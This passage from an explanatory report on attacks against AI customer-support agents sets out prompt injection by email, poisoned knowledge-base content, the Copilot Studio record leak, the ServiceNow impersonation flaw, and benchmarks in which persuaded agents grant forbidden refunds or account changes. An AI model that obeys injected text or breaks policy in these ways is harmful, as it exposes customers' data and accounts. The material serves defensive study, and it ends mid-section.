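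Companies usually confirm a fault before paying for it, so the bounties are decent evidence that real products have such faults, but they don't show how common the faults are. The total is self-reported, and the article doesn't name the companies that paid or give the number of systems De Ceukelaire tested. It also mixes findings from live systems with examples of attacks that ought to work.

### Trusting the sender's address

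The sender of an email can write anything in the From line, just as they can in the return address on an envelope. Mail servers can check whether a message came from the domain it names, but this check protects a customer only if the agent's software acts on the result.

One company's chatbot emailed customers a transcript of their chat and let them continue the conversation by email. It identified them by the From line. Researchers faked that line so the chatbot would treat their email as the victim's, then used a simple prompt to make it send the victim a phishing message. The message came from the company's real support address, so the victim had little reason to doubt it.

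Faking a customer's email address does more harm if the agent can show bills or edit profiles. The agent's reply normally goes to the customer's inbox, where the attacker can't read it. But some agents replied to everyone copied in, so attackers who copied themselves in received the customer's data. To prevent this, a company should reject email that fails checks on the sender and send replies only to the address on the account.

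Sender checks can still fail because an email can carry more than one sender address, and different programs may look at different ones. In the case Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe, the mail system checks an address on the attacker's domain, which passes. The agent then looks up the account for another address, Ana's, and replies to the attacker. The company can refuse email with more than one sender and give the agent only the address that the mail system checked.

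Ana's real account can even send an email that she didn't write. Many people set up automatic replies when they go on holiday, and these often repeat the subject line of the message they answer. An attacker can fake an email from the support desk and put a request in its subject line. Ana's automatic reply then carries his request to the real support desk and passes every sender check. The agent should ignore automatic replies, which mail programs usually label. The company can also publish a policy to ask other mail servers to reject emails that fake its address, which would stop many of the attacker's emails from reaching Ana.

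A simpler rule would cover all these cases by letting customers request privileged actions by email but never counting the email as permission. The agent can answer general questions and have Ana log in to confirm anything that affects her account. A customer who is locked out can't log in, so account recovery still needs its own proof of identity.

An attacker doesn't always need to know a customer's email address. Many support systems give each case its own email address containing a case number, and the numbers often run in sequence. An attacker can send one email to a hundred guessed case addresses, and his instructions will be added to the cases that exist. The agent may read them as part of each customer's case and send him a summary of it. Long random case numbers would make the addresses hard to guess, and the system should accept messages only from people already on the case.

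### Two programs, one address

In another attack, the attacker logs in as himself and still receives Ana's data. The email standard allows comments inside an address, and mail servers ignore these comments when they deliver a message. The attacker can therefore add text to his own address and still receive the company's verification code.

But the agent put the address, exactly as the attacker had typed it, into a web request for the customer's profile. The software that received the request read the extra text as a second email address, Ana's, instead of a comment, and returned her profile.

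Each program handled the address as its own rules allow, but the results differed, as they do for usernames with an invisible character. The same remedy works here. The server should replace the address with an account number as soon as the customer proves control of the inbox. Where software must put an address into a web request, it should encode the punctuation so that no part of the address can act as an instruction.

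This weakness is older than AI agents. PortSwigger's *Splitting the email atom* describes websites that infer a user's organisation from their email address. If such a website treats an address as belonging to an organisation but the mail system delivers its messages elsewhere, an outsider may get access meant for the organisation's members.

### Counting wrong codes by spelling

Some agents ask for a code before they perform a privileged action. One that De Ceukelaire tested emailed the customer a code before changing a phone number, and it blocked anyone who guessed wrong too often. But it counted wrong guesses separately for each spelling of the email address. An attacker could get three more guesses for the same account by adding a comment to the address, because the agent treated the result as a new spelling.

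Three guesses at a six-digit code will almost certainly fail, but an attacker can invent as many spellings as he likes, and each one gives him three guesses. If the code stays the same throughout, 100,000 spellings would give him 300,000 guesses and a 30% chance of finding it.

Ayoub and De Ceukelaire write that the method becomes futile if the company generates a new code for every attempt. That seems too optimistic, because each guess still has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, and 300,000 guesses have about a 26% chance of at least one success. New codes help mainly because Ana would notice thousands of emails.

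Counting wrong codes against the account stops the attack, however the attacker spells the address. But an attacker can then deliberately use up Ana's attempts and lock her out, much as attackers used up parable's password-reset requests during the Instagram takeovers. The company could ask for a different proof of identity after several failures so that Ana can still get in.

### Weaker checks on the telephone

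If the chat agent limits guesses properly, an attacker may be able to phone instead. Many companies have an automated phone line that verifies callers by its own rules and doesn't share the chat agent's count of failed guesses. The attacker can also hang up and call again. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire list three common checks, each with a weakness that the company can reduce.

| Check on the caller | Weakness | Remedy |
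|---|---|---|
| The caller's number matches the one on the account | Callers can fake the number that the system sees | Treat a match as a clue and require other proof |
| The caller answers personal questions | Outsiders can guess or look up many of the answers | Limit wrong answers per account, across all calls |
| The caller reads back a code sent by email | The same code may stay valid from one call to the next | Issue a new code for each call, and count failures together with those in the chat |

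The researchers took over one account by guessing the last four digits of a Social Security number, which have only 10,000 possible values. A person answering the phone might have become suspicious long before they guessed correctly.

Some phone lines now use a language model that converts the caller's speech to text and answers in a synthetic voice. *For Prompt Injection, Press 1*, Zhang's poster at DEF CON 34, presents an open-source tool for testing these lines. It places real calls, speaks attack scenarios aloud, records the answers as text and searches them for signs of success. The abstract gives no success rates, and neither does a press release from Zhang's employer (ProCircular, 2026) announcing a talk on the subject. Because a program like this can place calls unattended, companies can no longer assume that the telephone slows attackers down.

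### Codes in the support inbox

An attacker can also pose as another company instead of a customer. Businesses often use their support address to register accounts on other services, such as social networks, so an agent that monitors the support inbox receives the login codes for those accounts.

In the attack that Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe, the attacker first sends the inbox an email that appears to come from the social network and explains what to do with the network's next message. Then he asks the real social network to reset the company's password. The reset code arrives in the inbox, and the agent, still following the earlier email, passes it to a server that the attacker controls, which lets him log in as the company.

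The attack requires an agent that remembers instructions from one email to the next and can contact any web address. The researchers name X (formerly Twitter) only as an example and write that the method "should work" on agents with similar capabilities, which is weaker evidence than a confirmed takeover.

The underlying problem predates AI agents. De Ceukelaire had already written about getting into companies through their help desks when The Next Web published *Ethical hacker Inti de Ceukelaire on why he does what he does* (2017). The simplest remedy is to register the company's own accounts with an email address that no support agent reads. Restricting which web addresses the agent can contact would also prevent an attacker from getting the code out this way.

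### Public comments in the reference material

A support agent often answers from a knowledge base. Software called a crawler copies pages from the company's website into it, and the agent receives the passages that seem most relevant to each customer's question. If the crawler also copies comments from the company's public forum, the agent may treat a stranger's comment as company policy.

The researchers posted a comment about a promotional code that didn't exist. After the crawler's next visit, the agent could cite the comment to customers who asked about discounts. To staff, the citation looked the same as one to an internal document.

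A more persistent version of the attack relied on usernames. Some platforms let users register a name that gives their profile the same web address as a page crawlers routinely visit, such as the site map. At every visit, the crawler adds whatever the attacker has written in the profile to the knowledge base. In the researchers' example, the profile contained instructions that took effect when a customer typed a particular phrase.

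In a related case, a company's software used an offer number from the customer to find a file. The researchers could enter a file path instead of the number, making the agent read a file they had uploaded as a profile picture and treat it as a genuine offer.

Companies can prevent much of this by building the knowledge base from a list of staff-written pages and reserving the web addresses that crawlers visit. They should also reject offer numbers in the wrong format. Discounts and refunds should depend on the company's own records, so that a false passage can at worst produce a false answer.

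Human approvers can be misled too, because they may see a harmless version of what the agent read. One attack in AI Village's *Poster Archive* got past eight human checkpoints in a shopping system.

### The Copilot Studio test

Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, tested what an agent would reveal to someone who hadn't proved who they were. In October 2024 Microsoft published a video of a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents without code. The agent read each request in a shared inbox, looked up the customer's earlier projects and forwarded the request to a suitable consultant.

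Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a simplified replica of a support agent, with a file of about ten rows showing which employee handled which customer, a tool for reading records in the customer database Salesforce, and a tool for sending email. Any email to the inbox started the agent. When the researchers emailed it instructions, it replied with the name of its file. After a second email, it listed its tools, including an internal Copilot Studio tool that Zenity had not connected.

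In a second post under the same title, Zenity Labs reports that the researchers then used those names in emails to the agent. One email got the agent to send back the entire file, and another got it to send dozens of full customer records, as many as would fit in its reply. No employee had to click or approve anything.

The records weren't real customers' data, because the replica was connected to a Salesforce test environment (Mitchell, 2025, *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*). Zenity attacked its own copy of the agent, and McKinsey's may have had protections that the video did not show. On another page, Zenity calls its demonstration agent "misconfigured" because it let anonymous senders use privileged permissions. The test therefore shows that Copilot Studio let people build such an agent and did not block the attack, but it can't show that McKinsey's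 customers were at risk.

There is some evidence that the first stage works on live products. In *From Recon to Full System Prompt Exfiltration*, another DEF CON 34 poster, Akdag reports extracting the full instructions and tool descriptions of a company's support chatbot without logging in, as part of an authorised bug-bounty programme.

Zenity told Microsoft about its findings on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March, issued a fix on 24 April and paid an $8,000 bounty. After the fix, the emails Zenity had used no longer worked. Microsoft didn't explain the fix, but Zenity's tests suggested it was mainly a classifier, a program that tries to recognise prompt injection and block it before the model reads it. Zenity warned that attackers could get past it by wording their instructions differently. Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection*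 (2025), written by someone who admits to distrusting security companies' reports, agrees that the fix covers the attack Zenity described and that other attacks will follow.

Zenity advises companies to specify which email addresses can start an agent. That suits an agent for a few known clients, but it's much less useful for a public help desk, which must accept email from strangers, and it doesn't stop forged senders. Limiting the agent's tools would do more. In the replica, the software could have let the agent read only the verified sender's records and send email only to the company's own consultants. The same injected instructions then couldn't have gotten the records out by email.

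*Pwn the Enterprise*, a newsletter about the Zenity team's 2025 conference talk, reports finding over 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet. Finding an agent online doesn't establish what it can do or whether an attack on it would succeed. Mitchell's warning, based on this count, that more than 3,500 agents "remain wide open" to similar attacks therefore goes further than the count supports.

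The newsletter also describes an attack in which the attacker plants text in a public web form that creates support cases in Salesforce. When an employee later asks Salesforce's assistant, Einstein, about open cases, the planted text makes it replace customers' email addresses with one the attacker chose. Messages meant for those customers then go to the attacker. Einstein identified the employee correctly but mistook the attacker's text for the employee's instructions. The attack worked only where the company had enabled an optional action. Salesforce replied that it knew of the problem and was working on a fix, but gave no date.

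### The ServiceNow flaw

Large organisations use ServiceNow's software to run their internal help desks, and employees can reach its chatbot from other programs, such as Slack. In October 2025 Aaron Costello, who leads research at the security company AppOmni, found that an outsider could impersonate any employee when talking to the chatbot. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-12420 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

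ServiceNow accepted employees' messages passed on by other programs. The program authenticated with a secret and supplied the employee's email address, and ServiceNow linked the conversation to the matching account without asking for a second factor. But the connections that ServiceNow had added for AI agents came with the same secret at every customer, so anyone who knew the secret and an employee's email address could write as that employee. Two-factor authentication on the login page didn't prevent this, because the attacker didn't have to use that page.

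Costello thought this alone would have done limited harm, because an attacker could send support staff a request in an administrator's name but couldn't read the replies, which went to a preset address.

The AI agents made it much worse, because a user with the right permissions could start any active agent through an internal function of the chatbot, even one the organisation had never made available in a chat. ServiceNow also supplied an example agent that could create records in any table of the database. In his demonstration, Costello posed as an administrator and told this agent to create a new user with administrator rights. He then set the new user's password through the ordinary "forgot password" procedure and logged in with full control.

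The agent asked for confirmation before creating each record, but it asked in the conversation the attacker had started. He couldn't see the question, so he waited about ten seconds and sent his approval anyway. The confirmation could have protected the real administrator only if ServiceNow had sent the question to her by a separate route, such as an app where she was already logged in.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. Within a week, ServiceNow replaced the shared credentials and removed the example agent. On 30 October it updated most of the systems it hosts, according to its advisory, quoted in TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*. Organisations that run their own copies had to install the update themselves. AppOmni says that customers in ServiceNow's cloud needed to do nothing, but this may not have been true for all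 of them, because ServiceNow's description in NIST's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail* mentions separate updates for hosted customers with "unique configurations".

Willing (2026), in *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents*, and other journalists made the details public in January 2026. AppOmni, which sells protection for ServiceNow, called the flaw the most severe AI-driven vulnerability yet found. ServiceNow itself rated it 9.3 out of 10 and confirmed that an outsider could have done anything the impersonated user was entitled to do.

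Nobody appears to have used the flaw in a real attack. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) includes a 14 January assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that listed exploitation as "none", and Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps* (2026) reports no known cases. These reports don't rule out an attack, because actions taken through the flaw might appear in an organisation's records under a real employee's name.

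Costello warns that organisations may have built their own connections with the same weakness. He recommends requiring a second factor whenever the software links an outside conversation to an account, which would have stopped his attack at the first step. He adds that organisations must both change the setting and make sure that the script that links the accounts carries out the check. He also advises them to review new agents before using them and to switch off those that nobody needs.

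### Workplace assistants in shared conversations

An agent can also know who everyone is and still act with the wrong permissions. *Confused Deputies in Slack*, a DEF CON 34 poster by Beede, reports a month-long test of two assistants in everyday use at work. One handled IT and security requests, and the other helped software developers. They acted with the broad permissions of shared service accounts instead of those of the employee who asked. Hardy's compiler made the same mistake with the billing file.

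When several employees wrote in the same Slack thread, an assistant could mistake one for another and reveal data from a colleague's Gmail or Zoom account. Beede also got an assistant to post a phishing message in a channel that all staff could read, and found that access to the code-hosting service GitHub continued after a user disconnected it.

These were live systems, but the abstract doesn't give the number of attempts, so the test can't show how often the assistants made such mistakes. To prevent them, the software that executes tool calls should use the permissions of the person who made the request and send private results only to that person.

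In another poster in the archive, Yildirim and Kultekin tested whether an attacker's text could pass from one agent to another through a shared workplace channel. The first agent read a poisoned tool description and wrote a message in the channel. The second agent read that message during its normal work. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the second agent then made a tool call it should not have made, which happened in 21 of 26 tests. The result is weak evidence about companies' own systems, because the tests ran in isolated environments and AI Village publishes posters as submitted. Still, it gives companies good reason to have their agents treat messages from other agents like messages from strangers.

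## How often does persuasion alone make a support agent break its rules?

In tests published since 2025, customers who used only persuasion, without forged email addresses or hidden characters, got something the rules forbid in anywhere from none to about 80% of their conversations. The rate depends on the model, the rule, and whether the customer has prepared a story that seems to satisfy the rule.

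### A simulated customer and a written policy

Many of the tests build on an earlier one, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which had no dishonest customers. It is set in an imaginary shop and an imaginary airline, each with a database of 500 customers. The agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing the database. A second language model, GPT-4, plays the customer from a script that the agent can't see.

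In one task, the customer wants to change a basic economy flight. The policy forbids this, so the agent should refuse and offer to cancel the booking and make a new one. The researchers wrote all 165 tasks so that the policy allowed only one outcome. When the conversation ends, software compares the database with the one that should have resulted. If the agent changed the flight, the two won't match. The comparison can miss other violations, such as processing a valid return without first asking the customer to confirm it, because the database still ends up correct.

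The tools enforce some rules themselves. For example, they reject a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. Other rules, such as baggage allowances, depend on the agent to apply them, and these are the ones a customer can persuade it to break.

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. It succeeded in all eight attempts at fewer than a quarter of the shop tasks. But a wrong final database shows only that the agent made a mistake, and the mistake may not have benefited anyone.

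### Customers who plan a lie

*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) adapted τ-bench to test agents against deception. It kept 20 airline tasks in which the customer wanted something the policy forbade. For the retail tasks, it added a rule that the agent must authenticate customers before any sensitive action, and gave the agent a tool for doing so. It then included 30 tasks that tested this rule. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the forbidden action.

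Their attacker is a team of language models. One reads the company's policy and picks out the rules that would block the request. A second invents a false claim that would satisfy those rules, a third lists the facts the customer should avoid mentioning, and a fourth talks to the support agent. If the airline lets only insured passengers cancel, the attacker might claim to have insurance and avoid mentioning a change of plans.

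With GPT-4o playing both attacker and agent, this method succeeded in 70% of the airline conversations. Customers who asked for the same things without any strategy succeeded in 42.5%, so more than half of the agent's failures needed no clever deception. Emotional appeals raised the rate only to 50%, and persistence to 47.5%. When the researchers removed the model that invented false claims, the success rate fell from 70% to about 47%, so lies that fitted the policy accounted for most of the method's advantage over plain requests.

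Agents broke the shop's authentication rule much less often. GPT-4o broke it in 2.5% of conversations, three 2024 models (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3) in 16 to 18%, and Qwen2.5 in 32%. One likely reason is that the airline agent had to judge whether a claim was true, while the shop agent only had to check whether it had used the authentication tool.

GPT-4o's 2.5% comes from three conversations out of 120, so the true rate could be below 1% or as high as 7%. The attacker also had the company's full policy, which a real attacker might have to guess.

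### Newer models and a hidden policy

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models against an attacker who can't see the agent's policy. It includes 17 kinds of attack on a fictional shop, and the policy explicitly forbids the attacker's goal in each. In one, the customer tries to have a refund sent as a gift card to an outside email address without the required approval. GPT-5.6 Sol plays the customer. It is given a persona, a story and a list of tactics, such as urgency or claiming that another agent has already approved the request, and it chooses tactics based on the agent's replies.

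The researchers compared this attacker with simpler ones with the same goals. They also tried the attack after the customer had made an unrelated, legitimate request in the same chat. The table shows how often the agent failed.

| Agent | No strategy | Logical appeal | Small steps towards the goal | Story and changing tactics | Same attack after an honest request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12% | 14% | 14% | 28% | 42% |
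| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22% | 21% | 22% | 36% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 19% | 24% | 34% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17% | 13% | 25% | 42% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29% | 29% | 31% | 47% | 64% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 23% | 31% | 35% | 48% | 64% |

These percentages are probably higher than the rate of unauthorised actions, because they also count agents that resist the attack but then refuse a permitted request. Many of the tasks include such a request, which the customer makes after the attack fails.

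Generic persuasion added little for the first three models. A specific story with changing tactics added 13 to 16 percentage points, which is consistent with the airline results.

More surprisingly, the last column shows that every model failed more often when the customer started with a request the policy permits. In one example, the customer first asks the agent to name someone who can collect an order, then asks it to reissue a gift-card balance to a new email address. The first request does nothing to justify the second, but the researchers attribute the increase in failures to trust built up during the first task. Longer conversations don't seem to explain it, because splitting the ordinary attack into more turns had a smaller effect. Resending the policy to the agent just before the attack didn't help.

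### Refunds, transfers and account takeovers

Agents give in to some requests much more easily than others. According to *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), financial fraud was the only one of six kinds of customer-service abuse, which included disclosing personal data, that agents went along with when the user stated the malicious goal plainly. When the attacker disguised the goal, financial fraud succeeded 95% of the time against both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. An honest refund and a fraudulent one use the same tool call, so the agent can tell them apart only by checking the facts against the policy.

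*FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) ran 107 attacks on a simulated bank. Gemini 3.6 Flash handled 64.5% of them safely, Nemotron-3 Ultra 58%, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 53% and gpt-oss-120b 49.5%. Nine of the attacks were account takeovers, where the caller used stolen information or recovery codes. Gemini 3.6 Flash stopped eight of these, while Nemotron-3 Ultra stopped only three.

All four models did worst when a customer tried to use an account to move other people's money. Together they handled 5 of 36 such conversations safely. The customer may really own the account, so verifying his identity doesn't show whether the bank should make the transfer.

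The bank test also included 17 longer attacks in which an earlier event made an ordinary request suspicious. For example, a caller might guess a recovery code almost correctly, then supply the exact code. An agent that considers only the latest message would accept it. The best model handled 9 of the 17 safely.

These results are preliminary. Pai and Xian ran each attack only once against each model, and they work for a company that sells AI infrastructure. A language model judged the transcripts, and the researchers warn that it may approve a conversation in which the agent did something unsafe. But an agent could also fail without losing any money, for instance by giving the wrong reason when it referred a case to a human.

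The test also gave the agents the relevant policy documents, an advantage a real agent would lack. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to find the rules among the bank's 698 documents, its score fell from 64.5% to 51%.

### The study of classic persuasion techniques

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), the best-known experiment on persuading language models, tested seven principles described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, including appeals to authority, flattery and a sense of shared identity. ZME Science reports that the researchers asked GPT-4o mini either to insult the user or to explain how to make the anaesthetic lidocaine, neither of which is a customer service task. Over 28,000 conversations, the techniques raised compliance from about 33% to 72%.

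Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, repeated the experiment on three newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked the models how to make six regulated substances, and paired each persuasive message with a similar one without the persuasion technique. Across 126,000 conversations, compliance rose from 35.3% without a technique to 51.3% with one.

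The strongest technique was commitment, in which the user first gets the model to answer an easier, related question. It raised compliance from 47% to 83%, while flattery and similar appeals raised it from 19% to 26%. The researchers caution against using these results to rank the techniques, because the wording of each message also mattered.

The 35.3% depends partly on the study's design. After a pilot, the researchers chose substances for which the models sometimes complied and sometimes refused. The increase of 16 percentage points is therefore more informative than either rate, and it might be smaller for a request that models nearly always refuse.

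Changing an account differs from these tasks because whether the agent should do it depends on who is asking. Instructions for making a drug are no safer if the person asking is the user's sister, so the model can ignore that claim. A support agent can't ignore a customer's claim to own an account, because it should help if the claim is true. An attacker can therefore make a forbidden request look permitted by lying. The support agent may also have records it can check, whereas the models in the persuasion study had only the conversation.

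This may help explain why small steps towards the goal barely increased failures by GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 4.8 in the shop test, even though commitment worked so well in the drug study. The models and wording also differed, so the comparison is inconclusive.

### Nearly 2,000 human attackers

The largest test with human attackers was a public competition in March and April 2025, run by the security company Gray Swan AI and sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people competed for a share of $171,800 by attacking 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. They tried to make agents with simulated tools leak private data or take forbidden actions, among other things.

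The contestants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or about 3.4% of the time. The organisers also calculated success rates by session, which could include several attempts. By that measure, 5.7% of attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded, compared with 27.1% of those planted in material the agent read. For forbidden actions alone, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%.

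The 5.7% figure is the closer of the two to a measure of persuasion alone, but it includes many other kinds of attack. Common winning methods were fake operator instructions, text imitating the model's own reasoning, and false notices that a new session had started. These are direct prompt injection, and contestants who relied on a believable story might have succeeded more or less often.

The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks, covering all 44 scenarios, and tried them on 19 models. With one attack per behaviour, they produced 20 to 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model. With ten, they produced nearly 100% for most models. A beginner would need longer, but could avoid much of the work by using someone else's successful attacks, since attacks that worked on one model often worked on others.

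### A shop with real customers

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment in which a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, selling to employees for real money. Anthropic reported that in the first phase, employees used chat messages to get discount codes, reductions on prices already quoted, and free items, including a tungsten cube, from Claude Sonnet 3.7.

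In the second phase, described in December 2025, the company used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It also gave the shopkeeper better records and a second AI agent as its manager. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic points out that both agents used the same underlying model and had many of the same weaknesses.

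Customers could also mislead the shopkeeper about who was in charge. During a vote on the manager's name, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted for one option. The shopkeeper accepted this and, after further prompting, announced that a staff member called Mihir was now the chief executive. Humans had to reverse the decision. When Wall Street Journal reporters later took over a version of the shop, they also found ways to get free goods.

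Forcing the shopkeeper to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price was among the most useful changes. But the new design can't account for the whole drop in discounts, because employees had also grown tired of asking for them. Anthropic didn't report how many requests customers made, so the success rate is unknown. Still, customers found weaknesses the designers hadn't planned for, even when they were mostly playing.

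### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker who repeats a request faces the same model and the same policy. If a company measures an average success rate of 1% across 100 different requests, each request might work 1% of the time, or one might always work while the other 99 never do. In the second case, an attacker who picks one request at random and repeats it 200 times has only a 1% chance of success.

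The experiments by Nakash and colleagues fall between these extremes. The researchers ran every task four times, so their results can be compared with those expected from independent attempts. GPT-4o played the attacker throughout.

| Agent and task | One attempt | Four attempts, if independent | Four attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, airline | 70% | 99% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5, airline | 80% | Nearly 100% | 100% |
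| GPT-4o, shop | 2.5% | 10% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5, shop | 32% | 78% | 47% |

Except for Qwen2.5 in the airline test, repetition helped less than the formula predicts, because some tasks resisted every attempt.

That attacker started afresh each time, though. Someone who learns from each refusal can do better than the formula predicts, and someone who finds or copies a reliable method no longer needs many attempts.

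Limiting attempts per account reduces the risk to each account. If a company allows five attempts and each has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 5% chance of taking any one account. But an attacker who doesn't care which account he gets can make five attempts on each of 40 accounts. If the attempts are independent, he is back to an 87% chance of at least one success, and he will take about two accounts on average. A company therefore also needs to watch for failed attempts spread across many accounts.

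Counting chats would also miss multiple attempts within one long chat. Nakash and colleagues found that an agent that had rejected a false claim often accepted it when the attacker raised it again later. Counting each refused request for a privileged action would be safer.

Even if an attacker is limited to five independent attempts, each attempt must succeed less than 0.2% of the time to keep the total risk below 1%. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, a company would need to run about 1,500 independent test attacks with no successes. Each version of the basic shop test by Hashemi Rad and colleagues contains only 153 attacks, so even if none succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%.

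### What the rates leave out

Most of these tests measure whether the model follows its rules, which only partly determines whether an attacker can steal an account. The simulated systems carry out many forbidden tool calls that a well-designed server would reject. In the Instagram takeovers, the missing server check mattered more than the model's judgement.

Real money also changes how attackers behave. A simulated customer risks nothing by lying and doesn't have to collect the refund. A real thief might give up if the shop refunds only the original card, or spend weeks on an account that he can sell for thousands of dollars.

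*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) found that the rate of unauthorised changes also depended partly on which model simulated the customer, and concluded that rates from different simulators aren't comparable. The percentages for the airline, the newer shop test and the bank therefore can't show whether agents have improved since 2024.

Simulated customers may also be too easy to deal with. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) made them more difficult without changing what they wanted, often by having them hold back information until later in the conversation. Its results suggest that ordinary simulated customers can make agents look more reliable than they are.

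Some models won't play a criminal convincingly. Pai and Xian avoided using heavily safety-trained models such as Claude Fable 5 as the caller because those models often declined to impersonate a fraudster. Those refusals would have made the bank's agent look safer than it was. Hashemi Rad and colleagues had to discard some conversations because the simulated customer refused to play its part.

Finally, few of the simulated attackers learn from one conversation to the next. The customer in the newer shop test adapts to the agent's replies but doesn't remember earlier attacks. The competition's human contestants had a month to practise and saw their results immediately, which is closer to how real attackers work. But they attacked models from early 2025 and could use prompt injection as well as persuasion, so their success rate can't be used to estimate how often persuasion alone works against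 a current support agent.

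## Can training and filters make the model refuse?

Developers have trained models to refuse many attacks that worked a year or two ago, but nobody has yet shown a way to make a model refuse every attack. Training and filters are weakest against requests like the one in the Instagram takeovers, because the wording may be ordinary.

### Firmer instructions

The easiest defence is for the operator to change the instructions it gives the model. It can use sterner words to forbid changes of address without proof, repeat the rule after the customer's message, or put markers around text that came from outside the company. David C accepts that such markers make an attack harder. But stricter instructions did not stop agents from misusing their tools in tests by Kaya and colleagues, and neither did a repeated policy in tests by Hashemi Rad and colleagues.

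### Ranking instructions by source

OpenAI trains its models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of text in a prompt. System messages, which can carry safety policies, rank highest, followed by messages from the developer who built the product, messages from the user, and text returned by tools, such as an email or an order record. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher-ranked source.

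OpenAI's 2024 version of this training had only three levels and relied on other language models to grade the answers, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes the newer version. Each training example contains a simple rule from a higher source, such as answering only yes or no, and a message from a lower source meant to make the model break it. The model replies, and a short program checks whether the reply follows the rule.

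OpenAI kept the rules simple so that a failure would mean the model had followed the wrong instruction, not that the task was too hard. It also designed the tasks so that a model could not score well by refusing everything.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, 2026) reports that this training raised the average robustness of GPT-5 Mini from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests. In OpenAI's test of conflicts between a developer and a user, which most closely resembles a help desk, the score rose from 83% to 95%. The trained model became slightly less pleasant to use. Its preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40, and its win rate in chat against an older model fell from 71% to 66%.

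*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2026) trained models to reason about which instruction should take priority. This lowered attack success rates by up to 20 percentage points.

### Training on attacks

Developers can also collect successful attacks and train the model to resist them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described an automated attacker used to find weaknesses in the company's browser agent before criminals did. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduced a stronger attacker that trains against a group of defending models so that both sides improve. It found successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*.

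The Hacker News (2026) reports that the sample attacks included getting an agent to turn off two-factor authentication. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a test of direct prompt injection.

The improvement doesn't seem to have carried over to indirect injection. In a test by Anthropic, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% against GPT-5.5. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but both companies' results may be right because they tested different kinds of attack.

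Training a model on more attacks doesn't necessarily produce a better defence. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH. They trained copies of one small model on attacks from two automated tools. One tool supplied 7,132 successful attacks and the other 4,282. In the worst of three later tests, the copy trained on the larger collection failed 19 of 40 tasks, and the other failed 11.

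The larger collection of attacks gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. The researchers partly blame repetition, because a tool that finds a successful trick tends to reuse it with new wording. A company buying an agent that has survived "thousands of attacks" should therefore ask how many different techniques those attacks used.

The team then built a system that rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques. Agents trained with this system resisted nearly all standard attacks. But attackers who kept rewriting their text over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks, which the team had chosen as known weak spots.

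### Filters

A filter is usually a classifier, a smaller model that estimates whether text is an attack. The company can use it to screen incoming messages, outgoing tool calls or both, and can update it without retraining the main model. The company should remove hidden characters before the text reaches the filter, so that they can't disguise words.

The simplest filters block known phrases. David C warns against relying on them because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. Classifiers can recognise some new wordings, but they also interfere with legitimate work. In one of the Waterloo team's tests, a filter called PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than the team's own training did, but the agent using it completed only about 16% of users' tasks because the filter discarded every document it flagged, including the information the agent needed. A help desk with such a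 filter might discard the order confirmation that a customer needs for a refund.

### Twelve defences after attackers adapted

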